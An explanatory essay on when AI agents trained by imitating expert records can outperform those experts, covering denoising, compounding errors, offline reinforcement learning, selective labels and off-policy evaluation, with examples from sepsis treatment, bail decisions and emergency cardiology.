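Developers can also use expert records to train an agent. The simplest way is imitation, in which the agent learns to predict the recorded action, whether or not that action was right.

Take a log with equal numbers of decisions by A, B and C, the three invented experts. An agent that has learned this log perfectly treats patients as often as the three do on average, which means 83.3 of the 100 sick patients and 60 of the 900 healthy ones. If a missed case still counts as much as seven needless treatments, its expected cost is

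7 × 16.7 + 60 = 177.

This is just the average of the experts' own costs of 115, 158 and 257. The hospital would do better to copy A alone, or even B alone.

### Why a perfect imitator can't beat the best expert

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that this holds in general when each expert is equally likely to have handled any given case. Let f₁(y | x) be the probability that expert 1 takes action y in situation x, and so on up to expert k. A perfect imitator follows the average of these probabilities:

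f(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)] / k.

An agent's expected reward is the sum of each action's reward weighted by its probability, so the imitator's expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards and can't exceed the best expert's. More records don't raise this limit, because it holds even with unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern.

### Choosing the most probable action

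Developers can make an agent act less randomly than the experts in its log by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how closely the agent's choices follow the probabilities it has learned. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to total 100%. If 70% of experts would treat a patient, the agent treats her 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, 84% of the time at 0.5, and almost always near zero.

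At a sampling temperature near zero, the agent does what most experts would have done. If A, B and C make independent errors and the agent has learned how they split on each kind of X-ray, its cost falls from 177 to about 59, the same as for a majority vote among the three. This works even if no two experts have read the same X-ray, because the agent learns from similar ones.

An agent can outperform the expert it imitates, even if it learns from only that expert. A radiologist who knows the right answer, but picks at random between two options in 20% of cases because she is tired or distracted, is right 90% of the time, since half of her random picks are correct. An agent that always takes her most common action for that kind of X-ray is right every time, because it removes her occasion noise, the random variation in her own judgments.

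Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure players' skill without relying on expert agreement. They trained small language models on records of human games from the website Lichess, which had about a billion games for the period they used. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character of the game record without being told the rules, then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

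At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Lowering the temperature improved the choice of move a great deal in a few positions and only a little in most. This fits how weak players lose, by playing reasonably until they blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move in a position is usually not a blunder.

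The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' errors were less diverse, and they found that moves varied less in higher-rated games. They could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game, so the explanation is plausible but not established. They also point out that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

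### Denoising, selection and generalization

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways an imitator can outperform every expert it learned from. The paper tests each one with simulated experts who write about a network of invented facts, such as who held which job in which country.

The chess experiment was an example of denoising, which requires experts who make different errors and an agent that chooses the most probable answer. In another test, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at low temperature, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1.

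This is possible because each question had many possible wrong answers. About 20 of the 100 experts chose the right answer to each question, while the other 80 split their votes among the wrong ones. A hospital shouldn't expect the same for yes-or-no decisions. If only 20% of radiologists recognize a certain kind of pneumonia, the other 80% all give the same wrong answer, and the agent will copy it.

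Selection works only if experts handle more of the cases they are good at. In the invented example below, two specialists are each correct in 90% of cases in their own field and 60% of cases in the other's. The agent imitates both at a temperature of 1.

| Who decides | Heart cases right | Lung cases right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart specialist | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Lung specialist | 60% | 90% | 75% |
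| Agent, if cases went to either specialist at random | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Agent, if 80% of cases went to the right specialist | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The agent in the last row beats both specialists without any voting. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to handle each case. In Abreu and colleagues' simulations, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. A hospital may get some of this benefit if it refers cases to specialists, but it will not if it sends each X-ray to whoever is on call.

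Generalization means combining what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. One expert might know which town a person was born in, and another which country that town is in. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer. When it wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose to over 60%. Generalization is the closest of the three to having new ideas, but it worked least well. Abreu and colleagues also say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

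### Shared errors and outvoted experts

When most experts share an error, lowering the temperature makes the agent repeat it more often. In the earlier example, B and C mistake a harmless scar for pneumonia, while A recognizes it. An agent that imitates all three gives pneumonia treatment to two-thirds of the patients with scars at a temperature of 1, and to all of them at a temperature near zero.

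*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how much shared errors can reduce the accuracy of a majority vote, using AI models instead of human experts. When several models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Physicians may share fewer errors than AI models do.

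Extra votes add little when errors are correlated. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the formula

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.4.

Imitation can eliminate uncommon good practice in the same way. In some US regions, fewer than 40% of ideal candidates left hospital with a beta blocker after a heart attack. If nothing in the records distinguishes the patients who got the drug from those who didn't, an agent that always takes the most probable action will never prescribe it there. An agent sampling at a temperature of 1 would at least prescribe it as often as the region's doctors did.

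### Good reasons that the log leaves out

An agent that removes noise can also remove good judgment, because a decision based on an unrecorded cue looks like noise in the log. For example, physicians might admit the 30% of patients with faint signs of pneumonia who look very unwell, without recording how any of them look. The agent's training data then contains identical records with different decisions. At a temperature of 1, the agent admits a random 30% of these patients, regardless of how unwell they look. At a temperature near zero, it sends them all home, including those the physicians would have admitted.

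The agent may also learn to rely on the wrong cue. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot in a maze, where the wind affects both the expert's turns and the robot's compass. The compass reading therefore predicts the turn in the training data. An imitator that can't sense the wind may learn to follow the compass, even though the expert didn't use it to decide when to turn.

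*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of missing information, which need different treatment: the expert may have seen something that the log left out, or a disturbance that nobody saw may have affected both the situation and the action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can partly recover what the expert saw from the history of the case. For example, a physician who ordered blood cultures an hour ago probably noticed something worrying. But this clue disappears when the agent works alone, because the earlier orders are then its own and reflect only what it already knew.

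An expert can also be a worse teacher because it knows more than the agent. Gawas and colleagues trained agents to assign patients to physicians by imitating optimization programs, which served as the experts. One expert knew in advance which patients would arrive later. Agents that copied it did worse than agents that copied an expert that had to plan for several possible futures. The first expert's decisions were excellent given what it knew about later arrivals, but the agents copying it didn't have that information.

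### Small errors that compound

Each decision in the three-expert example stands alone, but most agents take many steps, and each step affects what they face next. The physicians in the log rarely opened the wrong patient's old X-ray, so an agent that does has few examples of how to recover.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how quickly errors can add up. If an imitator errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert encountered, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε. Mistakes accumulate this fast if one mistake ruins every later step. With a 1% error rate, an agent that never recovers averages about two mistakes in a 20-step task and seven in a 40-step task. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, it would average 0.2 and 0.4.

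Ross and colleagues' remedy was an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The agent attempts the task, an expert labels each situation it reached with what they would have done, and the developers add these labels to the training data and repeat the process. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to the number of steps in the task, provided the expert could recover from the agent's errors. This method requires an expert who is available during training and willing to judge situations that an unfinished agent reached. Ross and colleagues tested it on video games, where the agent's mistakes harm nobody.

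Later theory suggests that plain imitation can do better than the 2010 result implies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that with a common training loss and an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator's shortfall can also grow in proportion to the number of steps. When the expert's actions vary, growth with the square of the number of steps can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. A log that pools experts who disagree contains this kind of variation, so disagreement may make errors compound faster. The theory also assumes the model can represent the expert's rule, an assumption that fails if the rule uses cues missing from the log.

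AI agents that fix software bugs drift away from the experts they imitate. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared the histories of agents and their expert, a stronger AI model, on ten tasks. The gap grew sharply between about the 10th and 30th turns and kept widening after that. The researchers then let an agent start each task and handed over to the expert at a random point, so the training data included recoveries from the agent's own mistakes. A model trained on 961 of these corrected runs and 961 ordinary expert runs solved 39% of the test tasks, compared with 36% for a model trained on 3,000 ordinary runs.

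In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model label every step a smaller agent took. On the same benchmark, this beat the best competing training method by 3.9 points for one small model and 3.6 for another. The models in both studies are far weaker than the best agents of late 2026, so the results are useful for comparing training methods but not for judging what current agents can do.

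Corrections from a radiologist cost far more than corrections from an AI model, so Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SynAct*, looked for the decisions where an expert's advice matters most. They ran an agent on the same task eight times and found situations where different runs took different actions. They checked whether those actions led to different end results, and sent only the most consequential decisions to an expert. The expert, which was also an AI model in this study, turned them into short rules for the agent. Accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of benchmark and model, by 11.7 points on average. The selection method needs no correct answers, so a hospital could use it with human experts if it had a realistic simulation to run the agent in.

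### Filtering and weighting by outcome

Developers can give imitation some information about quality by training only on cases that ended well. A less drastic method keeps every case but gives more weight to those with better results. Advantage-weighted regression, which *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses as one part of a treatment system, typically gives each logged action the weight

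exp(advantage / β).

The advantage is how much better the action's result is than expected for a patient in that condition, and a smaller β favors high-advantage actions more strongly. These methods need a recorded outcome for each case, or at least for each sequence of decisions, and a good estimate of the expected result. Without a good estimate, the agent will learn to copy whichever physicians had the healthiest patients.

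Filtering records by outcome can also leave one kind of error in place. Suppose A, B and C each judge 1,000 patients, and their log contains 50 missed pneumonias and 180 needless treatments. If every missed patient comes back ill, the filter removes all 50 misses. But it keeps all 180 needless treatments, because healthy patients who take antibiotics stay well. The log records only what happened after the action taken, not what would have happened after the alternative. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. An agent trained on the filtered log would learn to avoid misses but not needless treatments.

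Bad work can also get through a filter when the outcome is easy to check. Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs in which the software passed its tests. In some of these, the agent had repeatedly read the same file or run the same command. Such runs made up less than 4% of the data for the larger model, but leaving them in reduced that model's success rate from 40% to 36.4%.

Filtering out failures also removes more of the hard cases, because experts fail on them more often. *LLM4Cov* (2026) cites work by Lan and colleagues showing that discarding failed runs leaves too many easy tasks, and that agents improve when training includes parts of the failed runs. Similarly, if a hospital removed the records of every patient who did badly, it would lose many records of its sickest patients, whose cases are where the agent most needs examples.

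### Learning from rankings and comparisons

People can sometimes say which of two ways of handling a case was better even when nobody can measure the outcome. In ranking methods, a model learns to give each demonstration a score R, usually by making

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

match the probability that people prefer demonstration 1 to demonstration 2. The developers then train the agent to get a high score instead of copying the demonstrations. This allows it to do better than the best of them, if the score is still accurate for behavior that nobody demonstrated.

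The ranking provides the extra signal. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, trace this approach to work by Brown and colleagues in 2019 and describe a related one in which people rate their confidence in each demonstration. They consider the need for these labels a limitation. The graders in the urgent care study produced labels of this kind when they compared the AI's recommendations with the physicians'. If graders share a mistaken belief, though, the agent will learn to satisfy it.

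Ordinary imitation doesn't show an agent which alternatives are worse than the expert's action. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained such comparisons without asking anyone to make them. They paired each expert action with a different one from an untrained model, and rewarded the agent for picking the expert's. Adding this exercise before imitation improved scores by an average of 5.85 points across three benchmarks and two models.

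The method assumes that the expert's action is better. This was reasonable in the method's tests, which covered household tasks, web shopping and simple science experiments, because the untrained models performed far worse than the experts. The assumption would be poor in the urgent care clinic, where the graders preferred the AI's recommendation more often than the physician's. The method would also train an agent to reject defensible actions whenever a case has more than one. Developers could avoid this by leaving out pairs in which both actions are in the acceptable set.

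### Reinforcement learning with and without trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn a reward, so the agent isn't necessarily limited to the experts' level of performance. The usual version needs a reward for each attempt and somewhere the agent can safely fail. Where both are available, it can improve a lot on imitation alone. In the study of critical training, reinforcement learning after ordinary imitation raised one model's success rate from 28% to 39.5% on web shopping and from 86% to 94% on household tasks.

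Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis combine imitation and learning from experience in one algorithm. Their agent follows the expert's records while these seem to help, and relies on its own experience once it estimates that it can do better. In simulated environments, it could outperform imperfect experts. A hospital can't let an agent experiment on patients, so the agent has to learn from a simulator, which may be wrong, or from the records alone.

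Learning from the log alone is called offline reinforcement learning. It needs a record of each patient's condition, the action taken, the next condition and the eventual outcome. From this record, the algorithm estimates the long-term result to expect from each action in each situation, called the action's value. The agent then prefers actions with high estimated values.

The main danger is that the highest estimates are often the least reliable. If 1,000 similar patients got a standard dose and 85% survived, while two got an unusual dose and both survived, a naive agent will choose the unusual dose. Developers can counter this by lowering the estimated value of rare actions or by keeping the agent close to what the experts did. Physicians also tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients. If the log doesn't fully record how ill those patients were, a helpful drug can look harmful,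 even with more records.

Researchers have studied this most closely for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians treat it with fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, adjusting both as the patient's condition changes. An early system, the Artificial Intelligence Clinician, learned treatment strategies from intensive care records (*Medical world models*, 2026). The review warns that such records reflect physicians' behavior and hospitals' habits as well as the effects of treatment, and that policies learned with a simulator built from them need testing on new patients.

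*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses imitation to limit which treatments it considers and outcome data to choose among them. Every four hours, a language model trained on clinicians' decisions draws eight suggestions from 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses. A separate model, trained on patient outcomes, picks the suggestion with the highest estimated value, avoiding those for which its two estimates of that value disagree strongly.

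The researchers used the records of 500 held-out patients to estimate how each approach would perform, scoring death as −1 and survival as +1. By one method, the clinicians scored 0.57, imitation alone 0.58 and the full system 0.69. Imitation roughly matched the clinicians' results, and the gain came from adding information about outcomes. By the researchers' main method, the full system's advantage over the clinicians was 0.214, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. When the value model could choose freely among all 25 combinations, it got a similar score by the first method, but its choices differed so much from the clinicians' that the records offered much less evidence about them.

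At a second hospital, the estimated advantage was only 0.058, with an interval of −0.043 to 0.172 that included zero. The researchers had retrained the value model on local patients but left the language model unchanged. They also restricted every policy they compared with the clinicians to doses with enough evidence in the local records. Under that restriction, even a policy that chose doses at random had the same estimated value as the clinicians, so the comparison had little chance of detecting a better policy.

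## Testing a claim that the agent is better than the experts

Agreement with the experts can't show that an agent is better than they are. Testing that claim requires knowing patients' outcomes, which raises the selective labels problem: a log records only how each patient did after the action taken, not how she would have done after the alternative.

The missing outcomes matter more for some disagreements than for others. Suppose an agent and the physicians in a log disagree about 100 patients. The physicians sent 60 of them home untreated, whereas the agent would have treated them. In the log, 15 of the 60 came back with pneumonia. If a needless treatment counts as one point of harm and a missed case as seven, the physicians' decisions add up to 7 × 15 = 105 points. The agent's would have added up to 45, one for each healthy patient treated, so the agent is ahead by 60 points on these patients.

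The physicians treated the other 40, and the agent would have sent them home. Nobody knows how many had pneumonia, since they all took antibiotics. If x of them had it, the physicians' cost is 40 − x and the agent's is 7x. The agent's overall lead is

60 + (40 − x) − 7x = 100 − 8x.

The agent could be anywhere from 100 ahead of the experts to 220 behind, depending on how many of the 40 patients had pneumonia. It is better if no more than 12 did, but the log doesn't include the number of pneumonia cases.

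*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers the general case. If the decision-makers saw information that isn't in the record, the data give only a range for how well an algorithm would do. An analyst can get a single figure only by assuming that the recorded facts explain whose outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case has some outcomes on record.

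In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova suggest filling some of the gaps with decisions on which experts consistently agree. If every physician treats a certain kind of patient, the analyst assumes that such patients need treatment. This may be sensible for training an agent, but it is no use for testing whether the agent is better than the experts, because it rules out any error that they all make.

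### Bail decisions in New York

The classic study of selective labels, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), covers 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. A judge had to decide whether each one would wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict this from age, current charge and criminal record. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear, but no one knows whether the jailed defendants would have appeared if released.

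The judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear, which suggests that the judges were not picking out the reliable ones. The judges might still have known the risk and accepted it. To test this, the researchers used the fact that outcomes are missing only for defendants the judges jailed. If the algorithm would jail someone whom a judge released, the record shows what jail would have prevented.

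Cases go to whichever judge is working, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues started with the defendants the most lenient fifth of judges released, then compared two ways of jailing more of them, either as the stricter judges did or in order of predicted risk.

| Who picks the additional people to jail | Rise in jailing rate | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
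| Stricter judges | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Algorithm, aiming for the same fall | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
| Algorithm, with the same rise | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

The strict judges jailed people from across the whole range of risk. If they had ranked defendants as well as the algorithm and differed from lenient judges only in their threshold, they would have jailed the riskiest people first.

The paper also makes a larger claim, on weaker evidence. The researchers estimate that missed court dates would fall by about 25%, with no change in the number of people jailed, if the algorithm made every decision. The algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to assume that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. The comparison in the table hardly depends on such an assumption. The estimate did hold up when the researchers assumed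 that judges had seen a good deal that the records left out.

The judges' unrecorded impressions don't seem to have helped them. The researchers trained a second algorithm to predict which defendants judges would release, then simulated releasing defendants in order from most to least likely. This imitation did much better than the judges themselves, which suggests that whatever else they were responding to was mostly noise.

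### Finding physicians' errors with a risk model

Physicians often know things that the records leave out, so a test in medicine has to allow for this. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, provide a good model. They studied how physicians decide whom to test for a blocked heart artery, using 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large US teaching hospital. Physicians tested patients in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to treatment for a blockage.

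The researchers built a model to predict whether a test would find a blockage, using 16,405 facts that were all available when the patient arrived. They used its predictions only to sort patients it had not been trained on into groups where physicians might be making mistakes. They then looked at what happened to the patients in each group.

Checking for needless tests was easier, because the results were on record. Testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with about $46,000 among the fifth with the highest. A common limit for worthwhile care is $150,000 per year of life saved, and 62% of the tests predictably cost more than that. Physicians may have noticed something about these patients that led them to order the tests, but the tests found few blockages.

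Missed tests were harder to establish because untested patients had no results to check. Physicians tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group. The model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk untested patients would reveal 2,738 blockages, about ten times as many as physicians had found in the same sample. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added the heart tracings (ECGs) that physicians had seen but the model had not used, the predicted risk fell for every highest-risk untested patient with a tracing. Anyone who relied on the first model's predictions would have credited it with finding many blockages that probably didn't exist.

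They therefore counted deaths and serious heart problems in the 30 days after the visit. Emergency physicians generally consider testing when the risk of such an event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients, so physicians were right not to test most of them, but it was 8.3% in the two highest-risk groups.

### Ruling out private knowledge

A high rate of heart problems among untested patients doesn't prove that physicians made a mistake, because they might have recognized the danger but judged a patient too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked this by looking at ECGs, which physicians order for anyone they suspect has a blockage, even if the patient can't be treated. Physicians apparently hadn't suspected a blockage in the highest-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, yet 4.3% of these patients had a serious event within 30 days.

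The researchers also compared shifts. Physicians test more patients on some shifts than on others, perhaps because of who is working at the triage desk, and patients don't choose their shift. Among patients in the highest-risk fifth, mortality over the following year was 2.6 percentage points (34%) lower for those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts than for those who arrived on the lowest-testing shifts. If physicians had good private reasons for leaving these patients untested, testing more of them should not have saved lives.

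The shift made no significant difference to health on average across all patients. Researchers who looked only at that average would have concluded that more testing was pointless.

The comparison of shifts isn't a randomized trial, and a team that orders more tests might also be more careful in other ways, although that extra care should have helped lower-risk patients too. The comparison also provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found similar over- and under-testing in 4.4 million Medicare visits, but they couldn't repeat the comparison of shifts because those records lacked arrival times.

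Some of the physicians' errors had recognizable causes. The model that best predicted their decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted blockages used 224. Physicians also gave chest pain too much weight.

The model found groups of patients whom physicians were misjudging, but it also badly overestimated the risk of people whom physicians had good reason not to test, so these results don't show that it should make the decisions. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that an algorithm can never look worse than physicians if analysts assume that physicians have no private knowledge.

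### Estimating an agent's results from old records

Many researchers try to estimate how an agent would have performed without looking for natural experiments. They take records of the experts' decisions and give more weight to those in which the experts did what the agent would do. Estimating the results of one decision rule from records made under another is called off-policy evaluation. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula. Each patient's record gets a weight

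w = product over all steps of (agent's probability of the logged action / experts' probability of it),

and the estimate is

value = (1/N) × sum over all N patients of (w × outcome).

Suppose physicians gave a drug to 80 of 100 similar patients, of whom 60 survived, and withheld it from 20, of whom 18 survived. An agent that never gives the drug would have matched the physicians' decision only for those 20. Because the physicians withheld the drug from 20% of patients, each of those 20 gets a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5, and everyone else gets zero. The agent's estimated survival rate is 5 × 18 / 100 = 90%, compared with 78% for the physicians. This estimate is correct if the two groups were equally ill. If the physicians withheld the drug from the mildest cases, the estimate is too high, because those patients were already more likely to survive.

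The method also runs out of data quickly when a task has several steps. If an agent always picks one action and matches the logged one 60% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, it agrees with a whole ten-step record with probability

0.6¹⁰ = 0.006,

or about 6 records in 1,000. All the others get a weight of zero. With equal weights on the remaining six, a single death changes the estimated survival rate by 17 percentage points.

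Gottesman and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a system to treat sepsis. Of the 3,855 patients set aside for testing, an average of only 25 received treatment that matched its recommendations throughout. Those patients had spent far less time in intensive care than usual. Under one version of the method, never treating anyone seemed to be the best policy, because the only records that matched it came from patients too healthy to need treatment.

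### The AI Clinician and its critics

The same problems came up in the dispute over the AI Clinician, the best-known system of this kind. Every four hours, it sorts sepsis patients into 750 groups and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported that the value of its treatments was "on average reliably higher" than that of the doctors' choices. They also found that, in a separate set of hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's recommendations.

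The second finding is weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated. Doctors give large doses to the sickest patients, who die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will seem to match the doses survivors received. Komorowski and two other creators of the AI Clinician coauthored that paper, which appeared five months before their own.

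Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, disputed the first finding. They pointed out that in the original paper's results, giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. The scoring method ignores cases where the AI and the doctors chose differently, so if an AI recommended something unusual for difficult patients, their outcomes would not count against it. Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system and described a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while the AI recommended no treatment.

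The creators replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They answered the last point well by noting that the critics had used a different model, different patients and a single case. They attributed the no-drug policy's high score to counting only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it recommended more vasopressors and less fluid than doctors gave. They also called the system a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment.

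I think the critics' argument about scoring was stronger. The reply shows that the AI Clinician didn't score well by withholding drugs from everyone, but a milder version of the same bias could still have raised its score. Komorowski and colleagues accept that little can be inferred in cases where the AI and the doctors differ, and those are the cases that matter for claiming that the AI is better.

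Eight years after the first AI Clinician paper, nobody has shown that patients do better when doctors follow the system's suggestions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment on how those suggestions change what doctors prescribe. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 pilot study* describes a bedside study that asks doctors whether each suggested dose seems appropriate, too high or too low. This is a useful safety check, but it measures agreement with experts. The study was due to finish in June 2023, and AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists its status as unknown. The review *Corticosteroids in septic shock* describes the AI Clinician as an influential example of a method.

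A newer project, OVISS, addressed the narrower question of when doctors should add a second drug, vasopressin. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, the researchers scored the learned rule by a form of importance weighting. They also compared patients who got vasopressin when the rule would have started it with patients who got it at other times, adjusting for recorded differences. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* reports 19% lower odds of death when doctors started the drug as early as the rule recommends. In the same article, critical care physician Natalie Achamallah points out that this supports earlier vasopressin, which guidelines already favor, but doesn't show that the AI makes better decisions than clinicians.

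### When severity looks like a benefit

Newer methods of off-policy evaluation use more of the data, but they can still attribute the effects of a patient's condition to the treatment. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested this on 44,894 stroke patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. Importance weighting left an effective sample of only about 94 patients, so Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model on all the records to predict the long-term result of the agent's choices.

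By this method, one version of the agent seemed better than the physicians, with a p-value of 0.0002. A standard sensitivity check suggested that only an extremely strong hidden factor could explain away the result. But a known factor, the initial severity of the stroke, could explain it. The score depended mainly on how disabled patients were three months later, which depends largely on that severity.

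Rhee then scored each patient by how much better or worse they did than their condition on arrival predicted. A patient with a mild stroke who recovered as expected no longer counted in the agent's favor. The estimated advantage fell by three-quarters, from 0.0101 to 0.0025, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The correction can also remove some real benefit, but Rhee estimates that loss at about a quarter, too little to explain the drop.

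### Blinded comparison with physicians

A tester can give the agent and some experts the same cases and have other experts grade the results without knowing who produced them. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model and two senior physicians each used the text of the health record to list possible diagnoses at three points in a patient's visit. Two other physicians graded the lists.

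The blinding worked. When asked to guess the source, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. In the urgent care study described earlier, by contrast, graders knew which recommendations came from the AI. The table shows how often each list included the exact diagnosis or something very close.

| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
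| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived and physicians had the least information, o1 did better than Physician 1 on a net nine of 76 patients. By the time patients were admitted, its lead was only two, which could easily be chance.

This is good evidence that o1 could diagnose from text at least as well as these two physicians, and newer models would probably do better. But nobody acted on the lists, so the study doesn't show that patients would be healthier. The graders also gave the same score only 54% of the time. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency physicians mostly have to decide how urgent a case is and where the patient should go, rather than name the disease. Physicians at the bedside can also see how distressed a patient is. The researchers call for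 trials in which the AI's advice affects real care.

The paper's largest gap between the model and physicians was on five written cases about what to do next. An earlier version of o1 had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using their usual resources. The scoring came from a consensus of 25 experts, so the result measures agreement with a panel rather than patient outcomes.

### Waiting for outcomes and randomizing patients

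A tester can sometimes learn who was right by waiting for the outcome. A woman whose mammogram looks clear may develop breast cancer before her next screening, and a radiologist can then check whether the earlier image showed signs of it. A hospital could record an agent's decisions for a year without acting on them, then compare them with what happened later. It wouldn't need expert graders, but the selective labels problem would remain, because the physicians' decisions would still determine which outcomes the hospital sees.

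Putting the agent into use tests the claim only if the hospital also has a fair comparison group. In a study of a sepsis warning system called TREWS, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* presents this as rare evidence that such alerts improve outcomes. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on. They may have responded faster to patients with obvious, treatable infections, who were more likely to survive anyway.

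Random assignment prevents this. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, describes a trial by Scott and colleagues in which a septic shock alert became visible to clinicians at different sites in a random order. Early sepsis treatment was almost equally common with and without the alert (39.0% and 38.9%), and the alert made no material difference to shock or to how soon patients got antibiotics. The predictions may still have been right, since clinicians may have ignored them or already known which patients were at risk. A trial tests how well the software and the people using it perform together, which is also what matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software.

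The review includes a method that hospitals can use when they can't randomize. Gallo and colleagues studied an alert that called a nurse and a physician together whenever a patient's risk score passed a cutoff. Patients just above the cutoff are nearly as ill as those just below it, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert. Those just above it were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need more intensive care than those just below. The result applies only to patients near the cutoff.

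Trials remain uncommon. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) conclude in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* that the clinical impact of these systems is still uncertain, because most studies develop models without testing them on new patients. One reason trials are uncommon is that they need many patients. Suppose that when the agent and the physicians disagree, 10% of patients do badly under the physicians' choice and 8% under the agent's. A trial limited to such patients needs about 3,200 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the two disagree about only one patient in ten and the trial randomizes everyone, the overall difference shrinks to 0.2 percentage points, and each group needs about 350,000.

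A hospital can therefore run a much smaller trial by having the agent and a physician decide separately, then randomizing only the patients they disagree about. Randomizing these patients is ethical only when a competent physician could defend either choice. This design also tests the agent's decisions directly, whereas a trial of alerts tests whether people use advice well.

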